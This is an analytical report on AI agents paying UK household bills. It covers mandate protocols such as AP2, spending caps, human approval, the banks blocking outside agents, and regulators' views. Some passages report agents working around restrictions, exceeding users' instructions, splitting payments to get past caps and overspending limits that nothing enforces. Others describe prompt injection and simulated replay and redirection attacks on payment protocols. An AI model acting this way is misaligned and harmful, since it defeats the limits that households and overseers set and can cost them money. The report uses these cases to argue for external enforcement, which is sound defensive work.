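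AP2 handles a single bill better than a household's whole set of bills. Its monthly frequency limit applies to the whole mandate, so a mandate with that limit would allow only one payment a month. The household could sign six payment mandates, each with a £200 cap, but together they would allow £1,200 a month. AP2 also has a budget limit on total spending, but it applies over the mandate's whole life rather than to each month.

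Alternatively, the household could sign a new mandate each month that names all six payees, allows six payments and sets a budget of £600. That restores the shared cap, but the household would have to sign twelve times a year, and the mandate would let the agent pay the electricity supplier twice.

The mandate types have changed since 2025. The first version of AP2 had a cart mandate for purchases the user approved in person and an intent mandate for purchases made in the user's absence. The intent mandate could include the agent's understanding of the user's request, written in ordinary language, along with product criteria and an expiry time. A separate payment mandate showed the card network and issuer that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

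Version 0.2 replaced the cart and intent mandates with open and closed checkout mandates, and gave the payment mandate a larger role. Before releasing a token, the wallet must now check the payment mandate using limits that software can test, such as a maximum amount. This suits unattended bill payments better, because a company can calculate whether £130 is below £200 but would have to interpret an instruction such as "pay the usual electricity bill".

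### What Visa and Mastercard require

Card networks can require participating companies to enforce the limits users set for their agents. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a summary by the US law firm Goodwin, lists Visa's requirements for companies that let users pay through agents. They must register with Visa, verify and authenticate the user's instruction, apply controls that match what the user delegated, and keep records of each transaction. Visa thus expects these companies to stop payments that go beyond the user's instructions.

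Mastercard puts more emphasis on the payment credential. In *Making agentic AI commerce a reality with embedded, trusted payments*, Mastercard executives Fourez and Haymond (2025) describe the company's "agentic tokens", which identify a payment as an agent's and link it to a specific authorised interaction. They write that every payment, including a recurring one, follows the permissions and limits the user has set, but they do not explain which company refuses a payment that breaks them.

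In March 2026 Mastercard and Google introduced Verifiable Intent, which is compatible with AP2. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* reports that Mastercard describes it as a tamper-proof log of the actions users authorised. Such a log could show that the household had allowed at most £200 for electricity. To stop a £1,300 payment, a company would still have to check the amount against that limit before approving it.

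Both networks' systems have handled real payments by agents since December 2025, according to *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), a working paper from GLEIF, the foundation behind a global system of company identifiers. The networks' controls apply only when the household pays by card, not when it pays the same electricity supplier by bank transfer.

Goodwin's advice to providers would make agents work more like direct debit. Goodwin recommends letting users easily narrow or withdraw an agent's authority, with the change taking effect before the next payment, and pausing for confirmation when the payee or amount is unusual.

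### A mandate for the household's six bills

Racioppi's definition can express the household's limits more exactly than AP2's current set can. The system, called Mandato, is still under construction and has no test results, but the definition is precise enough to work through by hand. It gives a mandate eight parts:

*M* = (*id*, *P*, *A*, Σ, Γ, *V*, *D*, σ)

| Part | Meaning | The household's choice |
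|---|---|---|
| *id* | A unique identifier | Household bills 2027 |
| *P* | The person giving the permission | The account holder, with a verified identity |
| *A* | The agent receiving it | The bill-paying agent, identified by its key and model version |
| Σ | The scope, a set of grants | The three grants in the next table |
| Γ | Conditions on the circumstances | Only sessions opened through the agent's usual app, for the purpose of paying household bills |
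| *V* | The validity period | 1 January to 31 December 2027 |
| *D* | Whether the agent may delegate to other agents | No |
| σ | The signature covering all the other parts | The account holder's digital signature |

Each grant in the scope, written *g* = (τ, Π, κ, *q*), consists of the tool the agent may use, conditions on the details it enters, an oversight class and an optional quota. The oversight class is "auto" if the action can go ahead, "confirm" if a person must approve it first, and "forbid" if the agent may not do it.

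| Grant | Tool (τ) | Conditions (Π) | Oversight class (κ) | Quota (*q*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading bills | Retrieve a bill | The biller is one of the six | Auto | None |
| Ordinary bills | Send a payment | The payee's account is one of the six; the currency is sterling; the amount is at most £200 | Auto | £600 a month in total; one payment a month to each payee |
| High bills | Send a payment | The same six accounts and currency; the amount is above £200 but at most £300 | Confirm | One payment a month |

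Racioppi defines quotas as limits on rate or on totals but leaves open whether software can count them separately for each payee. The example assumes it can. If it cannot, the household would need a separate grant for each of the six billers, and no single quota would cover them all, because a payment has to satisfy only one grant.

The agent sends its payment requests to a proxy, separate software between the agent and its tools. The proxy first checks the signature, the validity period and the circumstances. It then looks for a grant whose tool matches, whose conditions are all met and whose quota has room for the request. If it finds one marked "auto", it permits the action. If the only suitable grant is marked "confirm", it holds the action for a person to approve. Otherwise, it refuses the action.

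Suppose that on 12 January the agent asks to pay the electricity supplier £130. It has already paid £190 in council tax and £50 for water that month. The mandate is valid, the supplier's account is on the list, and £130 is below the £200 limit. The agent has not yet paid the supplier in January, and the payment would bring the month's total to £370, below the £600 cap. The grant for ordinary bills therefore covers the payment, so the proxy passes the request to the payment service. It also records the decision and the result of each check in a tamper-evident log.

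In February the supplier's clerk types £1,300 instead of £130, and the agent requests the payment. The supplier's account is still on the list, but £1,300 exceeds the maximum in both payment grants, so the proxy blocks the payment and logs which condition failed.

The limits can also be inconvenient. A £215 bill after a cold January would wait for the household's approval even if it were correct. If electricity rises to £138 while the other bills stay the same, the month's total comes to £608, so the proxy refuses whichever bill comes last. A monthly cap of perhaps £650 would suit the household better, though it would also leave more room for mistakes.

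The mandate also doesn't prevent mistakes that fall within its limits. If the agent responded to the £1,300 refusal by paying the supplier £200 on account, the proxy would permit the payment, although the household owes only £130. Racioppi accepts that restricting the agent's authority cannot make its judgement sound.

### Why the agent cannot enforce its own limit

If the household only tells the agent never to pay more than £200, the agent could still misunderstand the rule, decide that an urgent bill justifies an exception, or follow a fraudster's instructions.

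AP2's specification assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and treats every agent as a potential attacker. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around restrictions instead of stopping. An agent can break a rule this way without a fraudster's involvement.

Racioppi makes a related point about ordinary software. If the program that acts also decides whether it may act, a bug or an injected instruction can compromise both the action and the check at once, and no outsider can verify that the program applied the limit. Mandato makes this decision using fixed rules, without a language model. It restricts conditions to simple tests, such as ranges and lists, so that it can explain each decision with one line per condition.

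Dakota, a payments company with an agent product in early access, divides the work in a similar way. The agent only drafts a payment plan. A second authorised person signs a capped mandate, and the company's platform checks each payment against the caps again when it falls due. If the customer has withdrawn the agent's authority or the cap has run out since the signing, the payment fails. A check made only at signing would miss both changes.

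An outside check works only if the agent has no other way to pay. Mandato's design therefore requires the tools behind the proxy to accept connections only from the proxy. A bank's website does not have this restriction, so if the household signs a £600 mandate but leaves its bank login saved in the agent's browser, the agent can bypass the mandate by making a transfer through the website.

### Who is best placed to refuse a payment

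The household's bank, the card network, a wallet and the agent provider can each enforce limits, but they have access to different information and control different payments.

| Enforcer | What it can check | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | The payee and caps in each recurring payment consent | A shared cap across consents, and whether a bill is correct |
| Card network, with the card issuer | The merchant, amount and expiry date attached to a token | Bank transfers and direct debits |
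| Wallet | Every payment limit in the mandate, before it releases a token | Payments that use a credential held elsewhere |
| Agent provider | The bill, earlier bills and the household's instructions, whatever the payment method | Failures in its own controls |

The bank comes closest to the role a bank plays in direct debit, because it holds the customer's permission and makes the payment. It has no reason to trust the agent's account of what the household wanted. Under the open banking standard, however, the bank must treat each consent separately. It could still offer an overall cap across consents, because the standard permits additional limits on these payments.

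A wallet can more easily apply one limit to several billers because it handles the payments to all of them. AP2 requires the wallet to check the payment mandate before it releases a token. But the limit covers all of a household's bills only if the household pays them all through that wallet. If it pays council tax by direct debit instead, the £190 does not count towards the wallet's total.

The agent provider has the most information. It can see that a £180 electricity bill is £50 higher than last month's, while the bank can see only that £180 is below the cap. The provider is also the least independent enforcer, because it would be checking its own product. AP2 allows the provider to sign mandates with its own key instead of the household's, as long as the agent cannot access that key. Wallets and merchants then have to trust that the provider obtained the household's consent.

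The household could use both. It could ask the bank to enforce a £200 cap for each biller and the agent provider to question any bill more than £30 above the previous month's. The bank would then refuse the £1,300 payment even if the agent had approved it, and the agent provider would question the £180 bill, which is under the bank's cap.

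## The case for having a person approve each payment

In October 2026, several large North American banks announced that they were blocking outside agents from customers' accounts, even when the customer had given permission in advance. Bank of America argued that a person should approve each payment before the money leaves the account. For the example household, that would mean 72 approvals a year, one for each regular bill.

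### What the banks did in October 2026

JPMorgan Chase spoke first, when its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said on 13 October that the bank was blocking outside agents from logging in to customer accounts or acting on them. Hong (2026), in *'You don't want rogue agents'*, reports that he cited security risks. The ban covers paying bills as well as moving money, according to the payments news site PYMNTS in *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (2026). Faridi (2026) reports in *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts* that Dimon objected to letting in just any external agent. That leaves room for agents the bank has vetted.

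Bank of America followed a day later in an interview with CNBC. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that the bank restricted agents' access because it wants to settle who is liable for payments they authorise and believes a person should approve money leaving an account. It is also working with agent providers to ensure that customers can trace money an agent has moved.

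Citi bars third-party agents from logging in to accounts or making transactions on its digital platforms, which it says protects customers' accounts and information. Customers can still give some open banking providers read-only access. Albu mentions Wells Fargo for the size of its deposits but does not list it among the banks restricting agents.

The broker Charles Schwab took the same position that week. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that Schwab was blocking Muse, the personal assistant Meta launched in September, dozens of times a week. Later in the month, Royal Bank of Canada also blocked personal agents from its online banking, and PYMNTS's *RBC Blocks Third-Party Personal AI Agents Over Fraud Risks* (2026) gives fraud as the reason.

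There is little public evidence that agents have already harmed customers. PYMNTS's *Banks Crack Down on Unauthorized AI Agents Operating Inside Customer Accounts* (2026) cites a report by the news site Axios that large US banks were deleting agents they found in customer accounts. Axios also reported that some agents may have gone beyond their customers' instructions. But Reuters could not immediately verify the detections, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

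### Agreeing to a goal and agreeing to a payment

Bank of America's reported reasons, though brief, support a stronger argument. A household that tells an agent to keep the bills paid has agreed to a goal, but the agent chooses the payee, amount and date of each payment. Even a direct debit mandate, which leaves the amount open, names the payee.

The bank also cannot see what the household told the agent. If the agent uses the household's login to send £180 to a new account, the bank sees the same login and the same transfer whether the household asked it to pay a plumber, the agent misread an old invoice, or a fraudster hid an instruction in an email.

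If a customer disputes a payment a week after an agent makes it, the best record of their instructions is probably a chat stored by the agent provider, which has an interest in showing that its product worked. If the bank asks the customer to approve the payment on their phone, their approval gives the bank its own evidence that they agreed to the payee and the amount. The request also reaches the customer before the money leaves the account, which matters because a bank transfer is much harder to reverse than a direct debit.

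The case for having a person approve each payment is strongest when an agent holds a bank login. It is weaker for a variable recurring payment consent, because the bank can read the consent's payee and caps. A household that lets its electricity supplier take up to £200 a month has agreed to something far more specific than a goal given to an agent.

### The banks' interest in idle deposits

Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026) explains that many customers leave spare money in accounts that pay little or no interest, largely because they rarely look for better rates. An agent could compare rates for them.

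JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Albu reports an estimate by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, that paying 3% on that money would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined annual earnings. The average US checking account pays 0.1%, while agents could move cash to accounts paying 3.3% to 5%. A customer with $5,000 to spare would then earn $165 to $250 a year instead of $5.

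The $47 billion estimate is based on banks having to pay 3% on all the deposits. If they had to pay it on only a quarter of them, the cost would be about $12 billion. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, reports that technical hurdles and customers' inertia make it unlikely that deposits will move en masse any time soon. But even $12 billion would give banks good reason to welcome a safety argument for keeping agents out.

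Banks' interest in keeping deposits doesn't make the safety argument wrong, because a household can lose £180 to a fraudster whatever its bank earns on deposits. That interest also explains little about bills, since £130 leaves the account whether the customer or an agent pays the electricity supplier. Requiring a person to approve each payment would protect deposits poorly, because a customer could move the whole $5,000 with one approval.

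JPMorgan may be restricting outside agents to protect its deposits, which is a reason to look closely at how far the restrictions go. The bank is building its own service, Smart Cash, to sweep customers' money automatically, so it does not object to automatic transfers in themselves. It may reasonably trust software it controls more than software it has never examined. But if it refused an outside agent that offered the same safeguards as Smart Cash, protecting deposits would be the more likely explanation.

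US regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions, according to Albu, and officials think the law may need to clarify how customers authorise autonomous systems and who is liable when something goes wrong.

### What UK regulators ask of firms

The FCA leaves the choice to firms. In late November it published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its expectations of financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the FCA wants firms to consider whether they should act on an AI agent's payment instructions at all, whether they should take money from a digital wallet that an agent controls, and what liabilities could follow.

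A firm that deals with customers' agents should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. A bank that sees only a login could answer few of these questions, but a bank that has the customer's consent to pay a named payee up to a cap could answer more of them without asking the customer about each payment.

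The guidance also refers to the Consumer Duty, the FCA's rule that firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Firms must avoid causing foreseeable harm, which is a reason for caution about agents. They must also help customers pursue their financial objectives, which may include no longer having to think about bills. Freshfields ask whether the duty in effect requires institutions to accommodate autonomous payments for customers who want them.

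O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, reported on 30 November that the FCA thinks agents need clear limits to protect consumers. Clear limits are compatible with having a person approve every payment, but they don't require it.

The FCA had already published a joint statement on 30 October with the UK's competition, data protection and communications regulators, its partners in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026) explains how existing law applies to personal AI agents and how the regulators will work together as more people use them. In a joint letter of 16 November (DRCF, 2026), the regulators told ministers what they expect of firms bringing these products to market.

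More detailed rules may follow. PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that the FCA plans a framework covering agents' identity, the authority customers delegate to them, accountability and the execution of transactions.

### Whether people would read the requests

Direct debit is a counterexample to the rule that a person must approve every payment. Banks pay direct debits every month without asking the customer each time, and few customers would call those payments unauthorised. But customers have other protections, since billers are vetted, payments are notified in advance and the bank gives refunds. None of these protections apply when an agent logs in to a customer's account and sends transfers, so direct debit supports giving an agent advance permission only if other protections are in place.

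Approval also takes time. If the household is abroad for two weeks and misses a request, the £85 car insurance payment waits, and the insurer may eventually cancel the policy. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes one speaker on financial regulation who thought relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions was "unlikely to be realistic".

Nearly all the requests would also be correct, so a household would have little reason to read each one closely. GoCardless puts refunds at well under 0.2% of direct debits. If one in 500 of an agent's payments went wrong (0.2%), a household with 72 bills a year would see a wrong one about every seven years. Agents may well make more mistakes than billers do, but even at one error in 100 payments, the household would receive about 99 correct requests for every wrong one.

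Consumers want agents to ask permission before completing a purchase, according to PYMNTS. This stated preference doesn't show how carefully people would read the hundredth request. A high approval rate wouldn't show whether they were reading either, because people who read every request would still approve nearly all of them if nearly all were correct. A better test would plant wrong amounts and wrong payees among real requests and count how many of these people approved. Until someone measures this for household bills, the concern that people will approve requests without reading them rests mainly on reasoning.

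Regulators nevertheless appear to share the worry. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026), a law firm's reading of an earlier DRCF paper, lists among its themes that human involvement in significant decisions must be more than rubber-stamping and that businesses should set clear thresholds for when machines defer to people.

### What an approval screen can reveal

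Even a careful reader can catch only the errors visible in the payment request, which might show the payee's name, the amount and the date.

| Error | Could the household spot it? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| £1,300 instead of £130 | Yes, by reading the amount | Last month's amount beside it |
| £138 when the correct charge is £130 | Rarely | The bill, with the tariff and meter readings |
| The same £130 bill paid twice | Only by remembering the first payment | A list of recent payments to the supplier |
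| A payment to a company the household has never used | Usually | A label marking the payee as new |
| £130 to a fraudster's account under the supplier's name | No | A warning that the account number has changed |
| A payment that differs from the one on the screen | No | A technical link between the approval and the payment |

If an agent writes its own approval requests, a fraudster who controlled it could have it display £130 for electricity and send a different payment. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for preventing this. Everyone who wrote the paper is an executive of ChainIT, which sells the system.

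Their software calculates a digest from the payment details, including the payer, the payee, the destination account, the amount and the expiry time. A digest is the same kind of code as the hash in AP2. The person approves the payment with that digest. Just before sending the money, separate software recalculates the digest from the actual payment instruction and compares the two. If anyone has changed the destination account, the digests differ and the approval no longer counts. EU rules on authenticating payments already require a narrower link, between the customer's authentication code and the specific amount and payee.

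The digest proves that the person approved this payment, but the payment may still be wrong. If a forged bill persuades the household that its supplier has a new account, the household will approve the fraudster's account number and the digest will still match. Blackburn and colleagues accept that their system does not stop someone from deceiving an authorised person about an invoice, and that the money may then be impossible to recover.

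### Approval only for exceptions

One compromise is to let the agent make routine payments alone and involve a person in unusual ones. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes this kind of oversight, in which the value or risk of a transaction limits how far the agent can act alone. Blackburn and colleagues work through an example at a fictional company, Acme.

Acme's finance director, Jane, can approve vendor payments of up to $100,000 each, but needs a second approver for anything above $25,000. She authorizes a purchasing agent to pay approved cloud-services vendors up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month, in US dollars. The agent may not pass this authority on. It can prepare larger payments and payments to new vendors, but cannot make them.

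The agent receives a $3,800 invoice from an established vendor and proposes to pay it. Rule-based software checks the vendor, the amount and the agent's current authority. It then reserves $3,800 of the monthly allowance so that no other payment can use it, and issues a single-use credential for this payment only. The money goes out without anyone at Acme seeing an approval request.

The agent then proposes to pay $50,000 to a new vendor. This time the software requires current evidence about the vendor and the destination account, and it asks both Jane and the second approver to approve the same digest. After they do, it repeats its checks before issuing the credential. Their approval covers only this payment, so the agent's own limit stays at $5,000 and another $50,000 proposal would need both people again.

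The amount is only one trigger for a person's approval. A new payee, a changed destination account, a payment method that cannot be reversed or a material change in the evidence also triggers it. Blackburn and colleagues argue that asking a person to confirm every transaction "would make the delegation meaningless". Their example illustrates how the rules fit together, but it is not a trial, so it doesn't show how many bad payments the rules would catch.

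### The household's exceptions

The household can use the same approach with smaller numbers. Its mandate already holds bills between £200 and £300 for approval, but it blocks payments to new payees or changed accounts, second payments to a biller in the same month, and any payment that would exceed the monthly cap. The household could choose to approve those payments individually too, up to the same £300 maximum, and raise the cap on routine payments to £650.

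| Payment | What happens | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| £130 to the electricity supplier | The agent pays | Usual account, within the limits |
| £215 to the electricity supplier after a cold January | The household decides | Above £200 |
| £1,300 to the electricity supplier | The software refuses | Above £300 |
| £180 to a plumber | The household decides | New payee |
| £130 to a new account under the electricity supplier's name | The household decides | Changed account |
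| A second £130 to the electricity supplier in the same month | The household decides | Possible duplicate |

In a year with two high winter bills, one visit from the plumber and one change of broadband supplier, the household would receive four approval requests instead of 73. Each request could include the reason for it, such as "this account number is new", so the household knows what to check. If a supplier's account number has changed, the household should call the supplier on a phone number from an old bill, because a forged bill may also carry a forged phone number.

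The household has to decide whether payments it approves count towards the £650 monthly cap. If the £215 electricity bill counts and the other five bills are the usual amounts, January's total is £685, and the last bill of the month will need approval even though nothing is wrong with it. Leaving approved payments out of the cap avoids that extra request.

Some errors would still get through. Even if the household also had to approve any bill more than £30 above last month's, the agent would pay a mistaken £138 electricity bill without asking. A lower threshold would catch more errors but produce more requests, which would bring back the problem of people approving them without reading them.

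The requests also have to reach a person by a route the agent does not control. If the bank sends a code by email and the agent can read the household's inbox, the agent can approve its own exceptions. A fingerprint check in the bank's app would prevent this, as long as the agent cannot change which phone or fingerprint is registered with the bank.

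## Whether caps limit the loss when an agent pays quickly

A £200 cap limits each payment, but the loss also depends on how many payments go out before someone stops them. If *c* is the cap, *n* the number of payments and *B* the money available in the account, the household can lose at most

*L* = min(*B*, *c* × *n*)

Suppose a biller collects the wrong amount once a month and the household notices after the second collection. If each payment is capped at £200, the biller could take at most £400. Under the same cap, an agent that makes one payment a minute could spend £12,000 in an hour. It could empty an account holding £3,000 in 15 minutes.

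An ordinary software fault could make an agent pay repeatedly in quick succession, because an agent that gets no confirmation of a payment may keep retrying it. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed cases of agents spending more than their operators intended, including one user who reported an unintended bill of about $2,150. The money was spent on running language models, not on household bills, and Khan looked for failures, so the catalogue doesn't show how common they are. But retry loops were the largest group in Khan's wider set of 110 reports, and a payment agent could get stuck in one too.

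An agent can also get round the cap by splitting a payment. If the electricity supplier mistakenly bills £1,300, an agent that knows about the £200 cap could pay in seven instalments, each within the cap. *SoK*, a survey of agent payments on blockchains (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), points out that a series of valid payments can break the intended limit through repetition, splitting or timing.

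### A monthly cap and the night it resets

A £600 monthly cap stops the agent after three payments of £200, however quickly it makes them. If the cap applies to calendar months, though, the agent could spend £600 just before midnight on 31 January and another £600 just after. The household would lose £1,200 within minutes without the agent exceeding the cap.

Monthly limits on UK variable recurring payments reset at midnight UTC, either on the first of the month or on the day of the month when the customer gave consent, according to Yapily's *Mandate details*. With either option, an agent could spend up to one month's limit just before the reset and up to the next month's just after.

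A rolling cap never resets. Before each payment, the software adds up what the agent has spent in the last 30 days and refuses the payment if it would take the total above £600. The agent can't spend £600 just before midnight and another £600 just after, because the first £600 still counts.

However, a 30-day window is slightly too long for monthly bills. If the household pays all six bills on the first of each month, its February payments still count towards the cap on 1 March, 28 days later, so the software would refuse the March bills. A 28-day window avoids this because no month is shorter.

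If a payment system offers only caps that reset, a daily cap helps. With a £200 daily cap as well as the £600 monthly one, the agent could spend only £400 around midnight. It would need six separate days to spend £1,200, which would give the household several days to notice. But the agent could no longer pay the £190 council tax and the £130 electricity bill on the same day.

### One payment per biller

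Even a rolling cap can let one repeated payment use up the money for the other bills. Suppose the agent starts the month by paying the £130 electricity bill, gets no confirmation and keeps retrying. It can pay the bill four times, for £520, before the £600 cap stops it. The supplier has £390 too much, and the £80 left under the cap won't cover the council tax.

A frequency limit of one payment per biller per month would block the second payment, but it would also stop the agent from paying the £1,300 bill in instalments. In the table's scenario, the agent makes one payment a minute and can pay only the household's six billers.

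| Limits | Most the agent can spend in an hour | Most one biller can receive in that hour |
|---|---|---|
| £200 per payment | £12,000 | £12,000 |
| £200 per payment and £600 per calendar month | £600, or £1,200 around the reset | £600, or £1,200 around the reset |
| £200 per payment and £600 in any 28 days | £600 | £600 |
| The same, with one payment per biller in any 28 days | £600 | £200 |

Frequency limits suit bills better than most other spending. A household knows the water company bills it once a month, so a second payment in the same month is probably a mistake. It can't easily predict how many times it will buy groceries in a month, so a low limit would block ordinary shopping. EU payers can already ask their banks to limit how often a direct debit is collected.

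A correct payment can still break the limit if the payment dates vary. If the agent pays one electricity bill on 2 February and the next on 28 February, the second payment breaks the limit even though the household owes both bills. Having the agent pay on a fixed day each month prevents this.

Lewis Silkin's *UK Payments Initiative launches new open banking recurring payments scheme* (2026) describes variable recurring payments as designed to let customers limit how often payments are made. If the bank doesn't enforce a limit on the number of payments, a household can get much the same effect by setting each biller's monthly cap below twice the usual bill. For example, if the usual electricity bill is £130 and the cap is £195, the bank would pay £130 once and refuse a second £130 that month.

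If the household set each of the six caps at one and a half times the usual bill, the caps would add up to £900 a month. That is more than the £600 it expects to pay, but a retry loop at one company could no longer use up the money for the others.

### What slow processing adds to direct debit

UK direct debits have no cap, so part of their safety comes from being slow. The household normally gets ten working days' notice, and the money moves only on the third day of processing, which leaves time to query or stop a wrong collection. The biller also has time to correct its own mistakes, because Bacs lets it submit a collection up to 30 days ahead and recall it before a cut-off.

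The notice helps only if someone reads it. A household that reads it has days to act, but an agent can pay a bill seconds after the email arrives.

The slowness of direct debit is a disadvantage for billers. TrueLayer warns businesses that banks don't confirm a direct debit as settled for at least five working days. Faster payment methods give the biller certainty sooner but leave the payer less time to cancel.

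| Payment method | When the money moves | What cancelling stops | Payments already under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct debit | On the third day of the Bacs cycle | Later collections | The customer can stop one until the end of the business day before the debit |
| Instant transfer under a variable recurring payment consent | Usually within seconds | Later payments | They may still go through |
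| Card token | The card issuer approves the payment within seconds and the business collects the money later | New approvals | The business can normally still collect an approved payment |
| Stablecoin | When the blockchain records the transfer, often within seconds or minutes | Later payments, once the cancellation reaches the wallet or the blockchain | The payer cannot recall a recorded transfer |

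Banks differ in how they treat payments already under way when a customer cancels a variable recurring payment consent, according to Open Banking Limited. If the customer cancels with the provider, the provider has to tell the bank. Cancelling through the bank avoids relying on the provider to do this, which matters if the provider's systems are at fault.

Stablecoins are digital tokens designed to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar. If an owner has let an agent spend them from a wallet, withdrawing that permission may require another blockchain transaction, and the agent's payment could reach the blockchain first. Zhang and colleagues also note that delays and reordering on a blockchain can give an agent inconsistent information about whether it has paid, which may cause it to retry.

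Faster cancellation would only partly solve the problem. An agent making one £200 payment a minute reaches a £600 monthly cap on its third payment, probably before anyone has looked at a phone. Cancelling then protects only the next month's £600. Unless the system delays payments, only the cap can limit the first loss.

### Why every payment must count against one record

A cap also fails if the system checks two payments against it at the same moment. Suppose the household has spent £470 of its £600 cap this month and only the £130 electricity bill remains. The agent requests the payment, gets no response for a few seconds and sends a second request. If both checks read the total before either payment updates it, both payments pass and the household spends £730. The frequency limit fails in the same way, because neither check finds an earlier payment to the supplier that month.

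Khan tested a similar fault with several agents sharing one budget for model usage. The agents overspent in all 30 runs when the software let them check and update the budget at the same time. They overspent in none when a lock made each request wait until the previous one had finished updating the record.

Telling agents how much is left does not work nearly as well. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, tested teams of three agents that shared a limit of 20 computer commands on a task, with five runs in each condition.

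| What the team had | Runs over the limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A limit that no software enforced | 5 of 5 | The teams issued 57 to 72 commands |
| The same limit, with a live count on display | 4 of 5 | The median fell from 70 commands to 29 |
| Software that refused the 21st command | 0 of 5 | Every run stopped at exactly 20 |
| Separate fixed limits of 14 and 6 for two of the agents | 0 of 5 | The team made more progress on the task than with the shared enforced limit |

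The five runs are a small sample, and they involved commands rather than payments. Still, the difference between showing a limit and enforcing it is large. A household that shows its agent the remaining budget without enforcing it should expect some overspending.

Heng also gives an example of why separate checks fail. Two agents share a budget of 10, and nothing has been spent. If each checks the budget separately and then spends 6, both payments pass, but the total is 12. One remedy is to approve every payment through a single shared record, and the other is to divide the budget between the agents in advance.

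Bills are easy to divide because each one has its own payee. If two members of a household use different agents, one agent could pay the council tax, electricity and gas, with a limit of £420, and the other could pay the insurance, water and broadband, with a limit of £180. Neither agent would need a record of the other's spending. This is less flexible than a shared limit, since the first agent couldn't use money left over from the second agent's share when the gas bill rose.

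Without such a division, a second agent can double the limit. Open Banking Limited says a customer can give any number of consents to pay the same company, including through different providers. Because the bank counts each consent separately, two agents that each have a £200 monthly consent for the same electricity supplier could send it £400 a month.

A shared record also needs to count payments before they go out. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a payment ledger in which the software records each payment under a new identifier before asking the payment provider for permission to spend that amount. If the request fails and the software tries again, it reuses the identifier so the provider can recognise the retry. The provider must keep all charges under that identifier, including fees, within the approved amount.

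For the household, the first £130 request would raise the recorded total from £470 to £600 before any money moved. That would leave nothing in the budget for a separate second request. A retry with the same identifier would refer to the original payment instead of creating another.

This caution can block a correct payment if the first attempt fails and nobody records it. The ledger would still hold £130 for a payment that never happened. The software should release the money only once the provider confirms the failure, because a payment with no reported result might have succeeded.

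### Reusing a signed mandate

Someone who copies a valid payment mandate might be able to use it again, which is called a replay. Checking the signature alone won't reveal a replay, because the signature is still genuine. A faulty agent can also cause one by submitting the same mandate twice.

In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) at eBay studied this risk in AP2, the protocol in which the household signs limits and the agent presents mandates for individual payments. They built a verifier that checked only each mandate's signature and expiry date, then simulated three attacks while many requests ran at once: reusing a mandate for the same task, reusing it for a different task or merchant, and redirecting it to an unintended destination.

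The verifier stopped none of the attacks. Lan and colleagues then added two checks:

- **Context:** the mandate contains a hash calculated from details such as the task, agent, merchant and permitted action. The verifier recalculates it from the incoming request and refuses the payment if the two differ.
- **Single use:** each mandate carries a number that works only once. The verifier records the number and refuses any later request that carries it.

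The single-use check caught only mandates reused for the same task, while the context check caught only the other two attacks. Together they stopped every simulated attack in a test of 5,000 requests and refused no valid ones.

The full verification took about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions a second. Checking the signature accounted for about 2.5 milliseconds of that, which the original verifier would have needed anyway. The two new checks added about 1.2 milliseconds, too little for a household to notice when paying a bill.

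The result is better evidence that the extra checks add little overhead than that real AP2 payments are vulnerable. Lan and colleagues built the weaker verifier themselves, and it could hardly have caught these attacks because it looked at neither the context nor earlier use. They argue that the AP2 specification leaves both checks to the companies that use it. Version 0.2 does tie each payment to a particular bill, which should help against redirection if companies make that check. The test also used a mock merchant, so it doesn't show how often real companies omit the checks.

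Tests of other systems suggest that some companies make such mistakes. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) examines x402, which lets software pay for online services, often in stablecoins. The researchers sent more than 25,000 payment requests in 48 test configurations and found weaknesses including replay and services that granted access for payments that later failed. An audit of three software kits and four live services found 11 vulnerabilities.

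Single-use checks and spending caps serve different purposes. *APEX* (Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues, 2026) tested both in a simulated payment system where agents bought access to data. The system blocked all 20 attempts to reuse a payment token, whether or not spending caps were on.

A single-use check also can't replace the frequency limit. Under AP2, the household's standing permission has to work every month, so only the mandate for each payment can be single-use. If the agent signs a new mandate for the same £130 bill, the new mandate has a different number and passes the single-use check, but the frequency limit would block it.

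### When the cap refuses a correct bill

Tighter caps reduce the possible loss but also block more correct payments. If a £200 cap blocks a £215 electricity bill and nobody acts, the payment will be late. Bacs advertises direct debit partly as a way to avoid penalties for late or forgotten bills, and a tight cap could lead to those same penalties.

Refused payments cost billers money too. The Paypers' *Modulr adds cVRP to its Collections Hub* reports that failed direct debits rose 9% between 2025 and 2026. The figure comes from data cited by Modulr, which sells an alternative to direct debit. UK direct debits have no caps, so these payments failed for other reasons, such as too little money in the account, and caps would add another reason.

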